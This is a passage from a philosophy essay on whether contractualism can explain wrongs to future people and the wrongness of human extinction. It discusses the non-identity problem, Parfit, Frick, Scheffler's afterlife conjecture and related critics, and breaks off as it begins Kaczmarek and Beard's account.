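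She relies on the impersonalist restriction instead. Scanlon says that people must object on their own behalf. It is hard to see how Dora does that by pointing out that Colin would have been happier than she is.

Martin supports this with a case she calls Medical Program. A health service can offer one of two treatments for a rare and painful disease. Treatment A works better than Treatment B but costs more, leaving less money for other care. Each treatment suits only patients with certain medical characteristics, so the service knows that the two programmes would treat entirely different people. If reasons based on type were enough, a patient who receives B could object that "future patients" do better under A. But she would get no treatment under A, and the broad description "future patients" leaves out this fact, which matters most to her.

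Martin concludes that we must describe a standpoint narrowly enough for its reasons to match those of the people in it. An adequate description of Dora's standpoint would therefore include the fact that she would not exist under Conservation.

She considers one reply. If the health service did not know which patients would qualify for which treatment, it could sensibly consider "a future patient" in general. Each patient might then end up in either programme, and would face a greater risk of going without effective treatment under B. Kumar, who judges principles by people's prospects at the time of the choice, could say the same about future generations. Martin accepts this reasoning for the patients, because they are real people who, for all we know, could end up in either programme. She denies that it extends to Depletion because, in her view, nobody there is waiting to be assigned to one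 future or the other.

### How a defender might reply

The Medical Program case supports a weaker conclusion than Martin needs. Calling the woman who receives B a "future patient" is misleading because it leaves out a powerful reason she has to favour B. She is ill whatever the health service does, and only B will help her. Dora has no comparable reason to favour Depletion, since Martin agrees with Finneron-Burns that we should not credit future people with an interest in being created. So describing Dora broadly doesn't leave out anything she wants, and we still face the original problem that Depletion does not make her worse off.

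Another argument also supports judging by prospects. The community can be confident that the two possible populations won't overlap, but it doesn't know which possible people belong to which. Hurley and Weinberg mention an argument by Melinda Roberts that the same child could sometimes exist under either of two policies, though this is very unlikely. From the community's point of view, Dora was also very unlikely to exist under Depletion. Her conception depended on billions of accidents, and before the choice her chances of existing were tiny and about equal under both policies. Her life would have been better if she had been born under Conservation. So on the information available at the time, Conservation offered her the better prospect, which gives her a reason on her own behalf to favor it.

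This argument works only if the two policies would lead to populations of roughly the same size, since otherwise one of them would give Dora a better chance of existing. It also attributes prospects to her before anyone knows whether there will be such a person, and Martin could reject that. But someone who judges the reckless driver by the risk he took rather than the outcome has already agreed to set hindsight aside. Even if the argument succeeds, it compares the lives Dora might have had, so it cannot show that she would have a complaint if she were never born.

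### Wrong without wronging anyone

Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, accepts part of Kumar's argument and rejects the rest. He thinks contractualists can get around the problem but cannot solve it. His main example comes from Boonin. A doctor tells Wilma that if she conceives now, her child will have a heightened risk of incurable blindness. If she first takes a cheap pill every day for two months, the risk will be no more than average. Wilma can't be bothered to wait, and gives birth to a blind daughter, Pebbles. If she had waited, she would have had a sighted son, Rocks, instead. Pebbles faces hardships, but she loves her mother and Mozart's music, and is happy to be alive.

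A principle permitting what Wilma did would let parents expose future children to a serious risk merely to save themselves some inconvenience. People considering the standpoints of parents and children in general could reject this principle, so Katz agrees that contractualists can call the act wrong. The claim that Wilma wronged Pebbles needs further argument.

Katz explains the gap with a story about drunk driving. Abraham drives home drunk. If Bill is the only other driver on the road, Abraham wrongs him even if they pass each other safely. If Bill has decided to stay at home and the road is empty, Abraham still acts wrongly, but it would be odd to say that he wronged Bill. According to Katz, Wilma's carelessness made it more likely that whatever child she had would be blind, but it did not clearly impose a risk on Pebbles in the way that Abraham's imposed one on Bill when Bill was on the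 road.

Now that Pebbles exists, Wilma has to be able to justify her conduct to Pebbles in particular, so it seems relevant again that Pebbles owes her life to that conduct. Pebbles might regard her existence as a good that outweighs her blindness. Or, as R. Jay Wallace suggests, she might have reason to affirm her life and therefore be unable to wholeheartedly regret what led to it.

Weinberg holds that existing is not a benefit, so she would leave Pebbles's existence out of the calculation. Katz thinks it is arbitrary to blame Wilma for the bad things in Pebbles's life without crediting her for the good ones.

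Finneron-Burns argues that existence doesn't automatically outweigh the burdens that come with it, and that it is enough if a person *could* reasonably reject the principle. Katz replies that this is too weak. If a surgeon cuts open an unconscious patient to save her life, the patient has a serious reason to object to being cut, but the surgeon doesn't wrong her, because the reason for operating is stronger. To show that Wilma wronged Pebbles, we would have to show that Pebbles's objection prevails all things considered. Katz thinks reasonable people could disagree about whether it does, and that Scanlon's theory doesn't settle the question.

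If he is right, Pebbles may have no special standing to resent her mother. Courts would have a similar problem when a child born with a genetic disorder sues the doctors whose negligence led to her birth. Parts of Scanlon's work suggest a theory of which acts are wrong, and other parts suggest a theory of how people wrong one another. The second reading has a worse implication, which is that Wilma wronged nobody and did nothing impermissible if she could foresee that any child of hers would have a life worth living.

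### Being glad and giving consent

Hurley and Weinberg think that the argument from gladness rests on a mistake about consent. Parfit held that when people can't consent, we may treat them in ways they would later endorse. He argued that because the child of a fourteen-year-old mother is glad to be alive, the child would waive any right he had to a better start in life.

This could mean that the child, looking back, has to choose between his life as it is and no life at all. Hurley and Weinberg compare this to a threat. Someone who must choose between a life of hardship and no life will probably choose the hardship, but a choice made under pressure doesn't excuse the person who set the terms.

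Alternatively, it could just mean that the child is glad his mother acted as she did. But being glad of something is different from having agreed to it. In one of their examples, a plastic surgeon anaesthetises a woman in her sleep and improves her appearance without her consent. She may like the result, but he has still wronged her. In another, someone redecorates your living room exactly to your taste while you are climbing in the Himalayas and can't be reached. You would have said yes if he had asked, but he violated your rights by not asking.

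Hurley and Weinberg also use Parfit's own view against him. Parfit accepts that the child can be glad to have been born and still judge that his mother should have waited, because a later child would have had a better life. If gladness doesn't undermine a judgement about which outcome is better, they see no reason why it should undermine the child's judgement that his mother wronged him.

This is a good reply to Parfit, but it only protects a complaint that already exists. The surgeon could have respected his patient's claim by leaving her alone, and she would have kept her original face, whereas the young mother could not have given *this* child a better start by waiting. Hurley and Weinberg raise this difficulty in discussing Kumar's 2003 paper, which proposed that parents must not let a child suffer serious harm they could have prevented. They object that the parents could have prevented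 the harm to that child only by not having the child.

They suggest that parents and polluters fail to respect future people when they sacrifice those people's claims for their own convenience. They say that they are making room for a standard of proper care rather than setting one. A contractualist would need that standard before she could say what was owed to the people who die because of the Risky Policy.

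### Whoever will exist

Caspar Hare proposes that we can have obligations to people *de dicto*. A phrase like "my future child" can refer to whoever fits the description (*de dicto*) or to a particular person (*de re*). If a football club replaces its goalkeeper with a taller man, its goalkeeper becomes taller *de dicto* but not *de re*, because nobody has grown. Similarly, Wilma could have had a sighted child by waiting, although no particular child would have gained her sight. On Hare's view, a community could be obliged to look after the health of whoever lives in the distant future.

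This fits the way people think about posterity, since nobody who worries about the people of 2500 has anyone in particular in mind. The drawback is that the obligation isn't owed to any individual. As Martin points out, Hare doesn't hold that breaking it wrongs the particular person who later exists. Kumar does hold this, and that exposes him to Martin's dilemma.

Jeffrey Reiman uses Rawls's theory to argue that we treat future people unfairly in non-identity cases. People behind the veil of ignorance don't know who they are or when they will live, so they can't favour Depletion on the ground that they owe their existence to it. They will want to have a decent life whoever they turn out to be. But this works because they assume they will exist whichever principles they choose, and Dora can't assume this. The veil also replaces Scanlon's question, whether we can justify ourselves to people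 who know who they are, with the question of what people would choose if they didn't know.

### A decent life as a minimum

Other philosophers deny that a complaint must involve a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. In *The Moral Nexus* (2019), Wallace argues that future people have interests in food, water, shelter, a basic education and freedom from constant insecurity, because a flourishing life requires these things. On his view, they can object to policies that leave them without clean water, even if they would not have existed without those policies. Jussi Suikkanen bases a similar argument on particular forms of suffering, such as heatstroke and malaria.

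A contractualist following this approach would look at each possible future separately. She would ask what the people living after Depletion could say against it and what anybody could say against Conservation, and only then compare the strengths of the objections. The complaint belongs to an actual person and concerns her own life, so it avoids both sides of Martin's dilemma. Scanlon's 2021 remark fits this view at least as well as it fits Kumar's, because he describes the position of people whose conditions are *bad*, not worse than they might have been.

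Martin argues that this approach also faces a dilemma. If the good in a person's life can never make up for the bad, then everyone has a complaint about having been born, since every life contains some pain. If it can, then anyone whose life is worth living has no complaint, and the non-identity problem returns. Wallace takes a position in between, on which a few basic interests are so important that no amount of happiness elsewhere in the person's life can compensate for neglecting them.

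Martin suspects that this assumes what contractualists are meant to prove. Their procedure is supposed to tell us what people are entitled to, so it can't begin by assuming that they are entitled to water or schooling. She also thinks that appealing to such entitlements overrides the person's own point of view. If Dora judges that the good in her life as a whole outweighs the bad, it is strange for a theory about justifying ourselves to Dora to imply that she has been wronged.

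It is also hard to decide where to set the minimum. If it is low, it won't explain what is wrong with Depletion, in which people may live tolerably but much less well than they could have. If it is high, parents who have a child in poverty or in wartime may wrong the child, even when she grows up happy. Martin doubts that the parents' wish for a family outweighs her complaint, because on this view even her own happiness can't outweigh it.

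I think she is a little hard on Wallace here, because he doesn't treat every neglected interest as a wrong.

In his view, a person whose interest is neglected has an objection, which we then compare with the objections to the alternatives. A couple whose only possible children would have a disability would have to give up having children to avoid the objection, while the community in the Risky Policy would have to give up only a somewhat higher standard of living.

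The approach also handles the Risky Policy better than it handles Depletion. Its defenders usually count early death as a harm, so someone who dies of radiation at 40 has a complaint even if she was happy until then. In Depletion, people who are merely poorer than others would have been may have no complaint.

Martin suggests other directions, including complaints about unfairness or exploitation. She also discusses Tim Henning's argument that we should stop assuming everyone's life will be worth living. Real policies that damage the future usually raise the chance that some people's lives will be bad overall, and those people can object without comparing themselves to anybody. But if a chance of a good life can't offset that risk, the argument again counts against having children at all.

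Contractualists can also accept that the Risky Policy wrongs none of its victims but still condemn it on impersonal grounds, since Scanlon's theory covers only part of morality. Kumar thinks this is a bigger concession than it seems. We normally put what we owe to particular people ahead of other considerations. If we owe things to the living but not to those who come later, a politician who refuses to put present jobs at risk for the sake of the climate can claim to have his priorities right.

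## Whether the loss of humanity itself can count

Many people think we have reason not to flood the Grand Canyon, even if hardly anyone went to see it. Scanlon uses the canyon, along with rainforests and threatened species, to illustrate what he calls impersonal reasons. For him, a reason is personal if it has to do with the well-being, claims or status of someone in a particular position. A farmer whose fields would be flooded has a personal reason to object to a dam. So do people with a right to the land, even if the dam would make them richer. The canyon's magnificence is an impersonal reason to leave it alone, because it doesn't concern anyone's well-being, claims or status.

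Scanlon doesn't deny that impersonal reasons can be good ones. He says only that impersonal values "are not themselves grounds for reasonable rejection" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), which leaves room for a person's own objection to draw on such a value. The canyon's value, for example, gives a geologist good reason to want to study it. She can object on her own behalf to a principle that forbade her to study it, or required her to help blow it up, because it would make her live in conflict with a value she is right to recognise.

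Humanity's survival can ground an objection in the same way. Suppose a principle forbade everyone to have children, or to stock a shelter so that a few people might live through a disaster. Someone who thinks humanity should go on could reject it because it stops her acting on that belief. But a principle that lets her neighbours remain childless leaves her free to live by her values, so she can't reject it on this ground, even if they all remain childless and humanity dies out. Her grief at the prospect is a separate, personal ground. The strength of her objection to the first principle depends mainly on how much it disrupts her life, so someone devoted to a rainforest might have an objection about as strong if a principle made them give up similar plans.

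Scanlon excludes the rest because he thinks that people who act morally stand in a relation of mutual recognition with one another, and that acting wrongly means failing to live up to that relation. An engineer who floods the canyon may be a vandal, but she can't owe the canyon a justification, and if she can justify the dam to everybody it affects, she hasn't failed any of them.

Animals are a harder case because they suffer but can't assess a justification. Scanlon suggests that a trustee might consider principles on an animal's behalf. A dog's trustee can ask what would be good for the dog. This approach doesn't extend to civilisation, because a trustee for physics, for example, could only report how valuable she thought physics was.

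### Three supposed losses

People who say that extinction would be a loss beyond the deaths may mean the loss of happy lives, of civilisation, or of the only rational life we know of.

If people who are never born can't object to missing out on happy lives, the only remaining concern is that the world would contain less good. A contractualist has to treat this concern as impersonal, like the one about the canyon, even though it is about well-being and so looks personal at first.

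Finneron-Burns discusses civilisation and rational life together in *What's wrong with human extinction?*. She compares the end of human progress to the destruction of a monument like the Sphinx, and admits she finds it hard to see the loss. She sides with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought such things matter only in so far as they matter to human beings. If nobody is left who can appreciate a monument or a theorem, nobody will notice or be affected by its absence. She allows that perhaps we should preserve our species for the sake of biodiversity, as we try to preserve others. But that would have to mean that extinction is bad for the world although it is bad for no one. Such a reason is impersonal, so it can't count in favour of rejecting a principle.

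These are two separate arguments, and the second is much stronger. Pointing out that nobody would notice the Sphinx's destruction does little to persuade anyone who believes it has value of its own, since they already think its destruction would be bad even if unnoticed. The second argument is about whose objection the loss could be, even if the Sphinx has that value. We can test this on the idea that losing humanity would be worse because humans are the *only* known rational life. If astronomers found a thriving civilisation around another star, the loss of ours might seem less terrible for the universe, but a murder victim's complaint would be just as strong as before.

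A case in Finneron-Burns's later paper *‘Humanity’* separates the impersonal losses from the personal ones even more sharply. A virus spreads across the Earth and removes people's ability to reason. They survive, but without complex language, art or science. She argues that anyone who cares about humanity because of its achievements should think this no better than extinction. A contractualist would say that every infected adult can complain about losing her ability to reason, whatever has happened to civilisation.

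### Parfit's case for dropping the restriction

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that Scanlon should let people reject principles on impersonal grounds, mainly because contractualists can't explain what is wrong with Depletion while keeping both of Scanlon's restrictions. Parfit proposed letting those who do exist appeal to their impartial reasons. These reasons rest on the well-being or moral claims of individuals, unlike our reason to leave the canyon alone. But we can have an impartial reason to want future people to live well without knowing who they will be, and even when a different choice would produce different people.

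The change makes a large difference in cases of extinction. Suppose everybody alive willingly takes a drug that makes them permanently infertile, and they all live out their lives in comfort. On Scanlon's view, it is hard to find anyone who could reject a principle permitting this. On Parfit's view, any of them could reject it by pointing to the good lives that would otherwise have followed, if this reason is stronger than anyone's objection to having to keep the species going.

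Scanlon could reply that his formula covers only part of morality, so bringing about the painless end of humanity might be terrible without wronging anyone. This reply is consistent, but it leaves open what we should do when that part of morality conflicts with the rest.

Parfit tried to show that the best versions of Kant's ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism agree. (Rule consequentialists hold that we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.) Scanlon observed that how surprising we should find the agreement between Kant and consequentialism depends partly on how close Parfit's theories are to Kant's own. The Stanford entry makes the same point about contractualism. If Parfit gets agreement by first removing the restriction that kept the theories apart, people who found contractualism attractive because of that restriction will probably think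 he is now discussing a different theory. They may also suspect that the intuitions he uses to test the rival versions are those of someone already inclined towards consequentialism. However, Parfit's official aim was only to show that plausible versions of the three theories need not conflict, which requires just one plausible version of each.

Much of Scanlon's theory would survive the change. We would still compare principles by the objections to them, and a person could still complain about racism or a broken promise. But two things would be hard to keep.

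Contractualism's individualist restriction bans adding up different people's complaints. Suppose one living person may object that a trillion happy lives will never happen. Hers is a single objection, so it formally respects the restriction, but its strength presumably reflects the number of lives. The sum that contractualists excluded would then return as part of one person's reason.

It would also be unclear who had been wronged. Everyone has the same impartial reason to want a good future, including the person who destroys it. If that reason makes the act wrong, then either she has wronged herself as much as anyone else, or the act doesn't wrong people in the way breaking a promise does. A defender of Parfit might accept this and say that wrongness is less directed than Scanlon believed. That position is reasonable, but it gives up what set contractualism apart from theories about good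 outcomes.

### Principles that everyone could rationally will

Parfit's own contractualism, which he called Kantian, puts a different question. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably *reject* a principle, while Parfit asks whether everyone could rationally *will* it as a law for all. He called a principle optimific if things would go best were everyone to accept it. His argument, somewhat simplified, runs as follows:

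1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws.
2. A person can rationally will whatever she has sufficient reason to choose, meaning that she has no stronger reason to choose something else.
3. Everyone's impartial reasons most strongly favour the optimific principles.
4. Nobody's other reasons decisively outweigh those impartial reasons.
5. There are no other principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
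6. So everyone ought to follow the optimific principles.

The fourth premise needs the most scrutiny because some people will do badly under optimific principles, perhaps very badly, and it is not obvious that they could rationally will them. Parfit thought that we often have sufficient reason to do either of two things. For example, a woman could rationally give her life to save several strangers, and could also rationally refuse. Someone who bears a heavy burden under an optimific principle could therefore rationally will it, even though another principle would have spared her. Under Scanlon's test, the same burden might allow her to reject the principle.

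To bring Scanlon's test into line with his own, Parfit argued that when there is only one principle that everyone could rationally will, nobody's objection to it could be as strong as the strongest objection to each alternative. As the Stanford entry explains, this seems false when we must choose between sparing one person a great burden and giving small benefits to many people who are better off. If only personal reasons count, her objection to helping the many looks the strongest. Parfit needs the others to be able to reject the principle she favours because it would do less good. So his claim that the theories agree depends on dropping Scanlon's restriction to personal reasons.

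If the human future would be very good, the optimific principles will surely forbid people to end it. On Parfit's view, anyone who does so acts wrongly, partly because of the future that is lost. Everyone could also rationally will a principle that required fairly large sacrifices to protect that future.

But all this depends on how good the future would be. Parfit wrote only that our descendants *might* make it very good, as Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Mogensen also mentions philosophers who think that human extinction might be desirable because of the torment people inflict on animals. Toby Handfield argues that our impartial reasons to prolong the species will probably reverse in time. He thinks our descendants may one day have an impartial duty to end it, even though their attachments and projects give them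 reasons to live on.

If Handfield is right, impartial reasons, once admitted, could eventually count against survival as heavily as they now count in favour. Under Scanlon's theory, by contrast, even a very bad outlook for animals or for the universe is no ground for rejecting a principle that forbids killing people, however large the numbers. To defend such a principle, a follower of Parfit would have to argue that principles permitting the killing would do more harm than good, or that the victims could not rationally will them.

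### Humanity as a thing worth keeping

The alternative is to leave Scanlon's restriction alone and look for the value of humanity in another part of ethics. Frick takes this approach in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not merely useful to somebody, and that the fitting response is to try to sustain it. He thinks humanity is special partly because of our capacities for language and rational thought, our responsiveness to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history.

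Frick thinks we have reason to make humanity last but not to make it more numerous. We can cherish or protect something, he says, without wanting more instances of it. Wanting humanity to last differs from wanting more happy people. If happy lives were all that mattered, it would make no difference whether many trillions of people lived at the same time and then died out, or the same number lived one generation after another over a vast stretch of history.

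Finneron-Burns objects in *‘Humanity’* that the comparison with the Sphinx confuses humanity with individual humans. The Sphinx can last for millennia without anyone building another, but humans die, so if we cherished the existing ones and never created more, humanity would be gone within a lifetime. She suggests a forest as a better comparison, because keeping a forest alive means planting trees. Frick can accept this, and has told her that he doesn't mean to imply that extinction would be acceptable. He can say that the value belongs to the forest, and that we should plant as many trees as it needs. Nobody can say exactly how many that is, but it is clearly far fewer than we could plant. We could then have a reason to create people for humanity's sake rather than their own, which would fit his view that we have no reason to create people merely because they would be happy.

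It is harder to say exactly what we should sustain. Frick imagines generations that succeed one another without knowing that earlier people ever existed, and thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be lost even though the species survived. Mogensen suggests people who want to conserve humanity will probably care about descendants who resemble us, and won't count radically alien successors. But Finneron-Burns points out that if we value the capacities themselves, humanity could in principle continue without any human beings.

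*Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) opposes all views that add a value for humanity's existence to the welfare of future lives, arguing that they inevitably run into conflicts. For example, if humanity has final value however its members fare, there is some reason to prolong a world in which everyone is wretched. Frick avoids this implication by saying that our reason is to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state. But milder conflicts remain, such as between a smaller chance of a happy future and a larger chance of one that is mediocre but recognisably human.

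If Frick is right, someone who deliberately ends humanity fails to respond properly to something of great value. It seems natural to call that wrong in the broad sense, as we might call it wrong to blow up the Sphinx for fun, but it would not follow that she had wronged anybody. Nor would it follow that people who individually decide not to have children act wrongly, since each does very little to endanger humanity and would give up something important if required to have children.

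### Unfinished business

*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) gives a more historical account. It develops a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who felt it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it involves unfinished long-term endeavours. Knutzen tries to turn what Bennett treated as a personal preference into a reason that others should recognise.

The account depends on a distinction between things worth continuing and things worth completing. Art has no end point, so it is at most worth continuing. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to it. Knutzen compares such projects to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they never see. The goal must also be worth reaching.

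Knutzen thinks the value of this progress goes beyond the happiness it brings. For example, Knutzen thinks it would be meaningful for humanity to find a single theory of all the physical forces, even if finding it left people no better off. A critic might compare this to people forming a chain of lights that would make a beautiful pattern from space, where nobody will ever see it, which seems completely pointless. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry but replies that science, unlike the lights, is organised around something people already have reason to value. Insisting that science is pointless unless it makes somebody better off assumes that only welfare matters, which is what is in dispute.

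This account is of limited use to someone worried about extinction. The value is bounded, so this reason to continue would disappear once humanity had finished its important projects. The account also excludes justice, one of the three ideal goods on which Parfit's second camp relied, leaving the sciences and perhaps the arts. According to Knutzen, our reasons to build a just world aren't reasons to prolong the human story, because they are only reasons to make its institutions just if it continues.

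Knutzen claims that we have *some* reason to choose the future with more achievement, and that it would be appropriate to feel disappointed if that future didn't come about. Knutzen leaves open how much weight this reason has, and considerations of welfare might almost always outweigh it. On its own, this account implies that extinction would be regrettable and that we have a reason to avoid it, but it doesn't show that causing extinction would be wrong.

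### Rational activity

A simpler argument is that extinction would be bad because it would end rational activity, which is valuable. Owen Clifton rejects this argument in a paper whose abstract is published by Queen's University. He starts from two objections to the utilitarian account of extinction. One is the familiar objection that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. The other is that utilitarians can't explain why it matters greatly to save a utopian future but not a dystopian one, since an enormous dystopia might contain more total happiness.

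Clifton argues that both kinds of objection apply with more force to rational activity. We have reason to help people to be rational, for example by educating them, but this doesn't give us reason to create rational people. The problem of dystopia is at least as bad, because people living under tyranny still reason, plan and argue, and may have to do so constantly to survive. If he is right, the end of rational activity doesn't explain why extinction would be bad, so it can't explain why causing extinction would be wrong. This criticism applies less to Frick, since he values humanity in a flourishing state and reasoning is only one of the capacities he lists.

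### Against a person's complaint

Suppose that humanity has final value, and that the last hundred fertile women don't want children. Could humanity's value justify forcing them to have children? Each woman has an overwhelming complaint against a principle that would permit this, and it is not clear how a value outside Scanlon's theory should be weighed against such complaints. Scanlon's discussion of friendship, which also lies partly outside what we owe to everyone, is helpful here. He thinks there would be something unnerving about a friend who would steal a kidney for you if you needed one. A good friend recognises that other people have rights, and this is part of what makes the friendship worth having.

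The same may be true of humanity. Frick values it partly for its capacity to respond to moral reasons, and people who kept the species going by forced pregnancy would be damaging what they claimed to protect. This suggests that final value is a poor reason for overriding a serious complaint, though it leaves open whether some complaints could give way. Knutzen's reason would be a worse one because its weight is uncertain.

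The case is different when the complaint against continuing humanity is small. For example, the last woman alive might have a machine that would raise a new generation from stored embryos, and raise them well. Starting it would take an afternoon that she would rather spend in the garden. Nobody else exists to object, and the children will never exist if she doesn't start it, so on Scanlon's formula no one could reasonably reject a principle that lets her stay in the garden. If Frick is right about the value of humanity, that value surely outweighs an afternoon's gardening, and she would be wrong not to start the machine, even though she would wrong no one by leaving it off.

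## The objections of those alive at the end, and of the dead

People who live through an extinction, or who know that one is coming, can object to it as they could to any other harm. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns argues that extinction is wrong only because of their objections. The physical and psychological harms she accepts as grounds for objecting include unwanted death, pain, losing control of one's own body, and the despair of people whose projects have come to nothing. On her view, many ways of causing extinction wrong people, though extinction in itself wrongs nobody.

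### Six ways to go extinct

A nuclear war that kills everyone is wrong for the same reason as a smaller massacre. The victims die, many of them slowly, from burns or radiation sickness. Their objection to the war is far stronger than anyone's objection to leaving the missiles in their silos.

Suppose a government sterilises the whole population by putting a painless drug in the water, and everyone then lives comfortably to old age. The government has still interfered with people's bodies and made one of the most important decisions of their lives for them. Even someone who never wanted children can object, because the decision was hers. It would be just as wrong to do this to a single town while the rest of the species kept having children.

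No one causes an asteroid impact, but suppose governments could deflect an asteroid cheaply and decided not to. The people it killed could reject any principle that let officials stand by, so the verdict is the same as for the war. The verdict might change if deflecting the asteroid required sacrifices as terrible as the impact, because the people making them would have similarly strong objections.

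A harder case is a gas that kills everyone painlessly in their sleep. It causes no trauma, since nobody sees it coming and nobody is left to grieve. The sleepers' deaths are still enough to make the killing wrong, because they wanted to go on living, had years ahead of them, and never agreed to give them up. A follower of Epicurus would object that death harms none of them, since the dead aren't there to be worse off. But that reasoning would make it equally innocent to gas one sleeping hermit whom nobody would miss, and hardly anyone believes this.

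Parents might also bring about extinction by altering their embryos so that none of their children could ever reproduce. The parents lose nothing they want, but their children can object that someone else decided whether they could have a family, and that they must live as the last generation. It is less certain that the children can object if the parents select infertile embryos instead of altering healthy ones, because a fertile child would then have been a different child, which raises the non-identity problem again. The children would need a complaint that doesn't compare their lives with an alternative, and infertility alone may not make a life bad enough to support one.

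Finally, everybody might decide against having children. No one would die early, and each person would have done what she wanted with her own body. The only way to stop them would be to force some of them to have children, and those people would have a far stronger objection to being forced than anyone has to leaving them alone. Humanity would then end without anyone having acted wrongly.

### Living without successors

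Despair is the least familiar of these grounds. It isn't obvious why people who will live to old age should care so much about what happens after they die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives the fullest explanation in two lectures. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he asks us to suppose that we will live a normal life span, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death.

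He thinks we would be horrified by this, and that few of us would be indifferent because we wouldn't be there to see it. We also wouldn't decide whether to welcome the collision by adding up the joys and torments it would prevent. We would be horrified partly because the asteroid would kill the people we love, but many of our activities would also lose their point. A cancer researcher knows that a cure may be decades away and that most of the benefit will go to people who live later. She can work cheerfully even though she expects to die before anyone finishes the research, but she can hardly do so if she expects everyone else to be dead as well.

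To separate this reaction from fear for our loved ones, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can still expect to live to a normal age, but James imagines a listless population whose government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex, in case fertility returns. Scheffler assumes only that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture. By "afterlife" he means the continued existence of other people after one's own death.

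Scheffler agrees that the youngest people would be worried partly because nobody would be left to grow food or nurse them in their last years. Knowing this might also make them less willing to support their own elders. A sceptic might say that this is their only worry, but Scheffler finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity calmly if they had well-programmed robots to care for them. A contractualist can also appeal to the fear of neglect, since dying of neglect in old age is as strong a ground for complaint as any other.

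### How strong the complaint is

Scheffler concludes that, in certain respects, it matters more to us that strangers come into existence than that we ourselves survive. If so, the last generation might seem to have a stronger complaint than a murder victim. His evidence is that people would treat universal infertility as a catastrophe, whereas they carry on happily knowing that everyone now alive will die. But in both situations people die at the usual age. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether someone would choose to die at thirty so that humanity could continue, which is closer to what a contractualist needs to know to compare a murder victim's burden with the last generation's.

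Other philosophers think Scheffler exaggerates the damage. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive quite robustly in both of his scenarios. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, grants that people might react as Scheffler expects but asks whether they ought to. His example is Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it or discuss it with anyone who wasn't there. If Alice learns halfway through carving it that humanity has become infertile, the same people will enjoy it just as much. Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value it less, though he admits that reasonable people may disagree.

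He adds that most people's careers and hobbies are meant to affect people who already exist. Those who do lose something could take up other equally meaningful projects, so their lives need not be worse overall. It might still be fitting for them to lament the end of humanity.

Timmerman seems right about Alice, but his argument about substitutes weakens a complaint less than it first appears to. A researcher who has spent thirty years on a disease doesn't get those years back by learning to carve ice. For people who wanted to raise children, there may be no substitute for what they lose. Having to abandon the work one has built a life around is a burden even if other worthwhile work is available. But a person who laments the end of humanity without being any worse off is responding to an impersonal loss, so she has no personal ground for rejecting a principle.

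The collapse of people's projects is also a firmer basis for an objection than their misery. People can be miserable about almost anything, including their neighbours' religion, and a contractualist shouldn't let them strengthen their objections just by becoming more upset. The researcher's complaint is that she has devoted her life to something that will now help almost nobody, and that is true however upset she is.

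So the last generation has a serious complaint, but its strength depends on the reasons others have for acting as they do. A company that kept selling a pesticide it knew was slowly sterilising everyone would have no good reply, even setting aside the injury to people's bodies. A woman who doesn't want a child has a very good one, because being required to carry a child so that her neighbours' research kept its point would burden her more than losing that point would burden them.

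### Whether people have to know

Despair is not the whole complaint of those alive at the end. If it were, a government that had caused universal infertility could deal with it by giving everyone a drug that made them believe babies were still being born somewhere else. Scheffler uses a similar drug to bring out what we care about. He supposes that an all-powerful being offers to make our activities matter to us again, either by restoring humanity's future or by giving us a drug that makes us falsely believe it has one. We wouldn't regard these as equally good, because after taking the drug we would be mistaken to value our work.

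He infers that we take the value of many activities to depend on whether people will in fact live after us, not only on whether we believe they will. He grants that we might be wrong about this, and that people in an infertile world might lose confidence in activities that were still worthwhile. He finds it hard to believe that cancer research would still be worthwhile in such a world, since nobody could reach its goal. He is less certain about a historian's work on the Bulgarian army.

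Contractualists readily accept complaints about things people never discover. A man who deceives his wife for forty years wrongs her even if she dies content. Similarly, someone can have a complaint if her life's work will come to nothing because of what others have done, even if she dies believing that it will help people for centuries. Her complaint is probably weaker than that of someone who knows, because she never despairs or has to start again.

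An extinction that nobody foresees is therefore less of a gap in Finneron-Burns's account than it may seem, because it is very hard to describe one that escapes everyone's notice and also shortens nobody's life. If people stop being born, somebody will notice. If people are born right up until the extinction, it must kill some of them young, and they can object to that whether or not they saw it coming.

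### If everybody agrees

Extinction by agreement is a more serious test. Suppose everyone alive wants humanity to end, and they all take a pill that makes them sterile. They aren't in despair, because they want this. The researchers have finished their work or lost interest in it, and machines will look after the old.

Even so, "everyone" has to include the children. A three-year-old can't agree to be sterilised, and she will live longest with the adults' decision. By twenty-five she may want a family, or wish there were somebody to teach. She could reject a principle that let the adults give her the pill. The adults could avoid her objection by leaving her fertile and letting her decide when she grows up. But then humanity ends only if the youngest people, one after another, freely choose to have no children, which is voluntary childlessness again.

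People might all agree not to have children, or they might each decide against it for their own reasons. In the second case, some of them might be heartbroken if nobody else had any, and Scheffler's conjecture gives them a complaint about the result. The others can still reply that they have the right to decide what happens to their own bodies. So a contractualist who considers only the living and those who will be born has to accept that both versions are permissible, provided that nobody forces or deceives anyone and the last people have proper care. Anyone who finds this conclusion unbelievable has to look for somebody else who could object.

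### What the dead could object to

Kaczmarek and Beard think that the dead can. They call their proposal the Unfinished Business Account, though it differs from Knutzen's argument about unfinished projects because it concerns what we owe to the people who made sacrifices for them. In Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, a reply to Finneron-Burns from 2022, the account has roughly these steps:

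1. Someone makes a great sacrifice that she had no duty to make.
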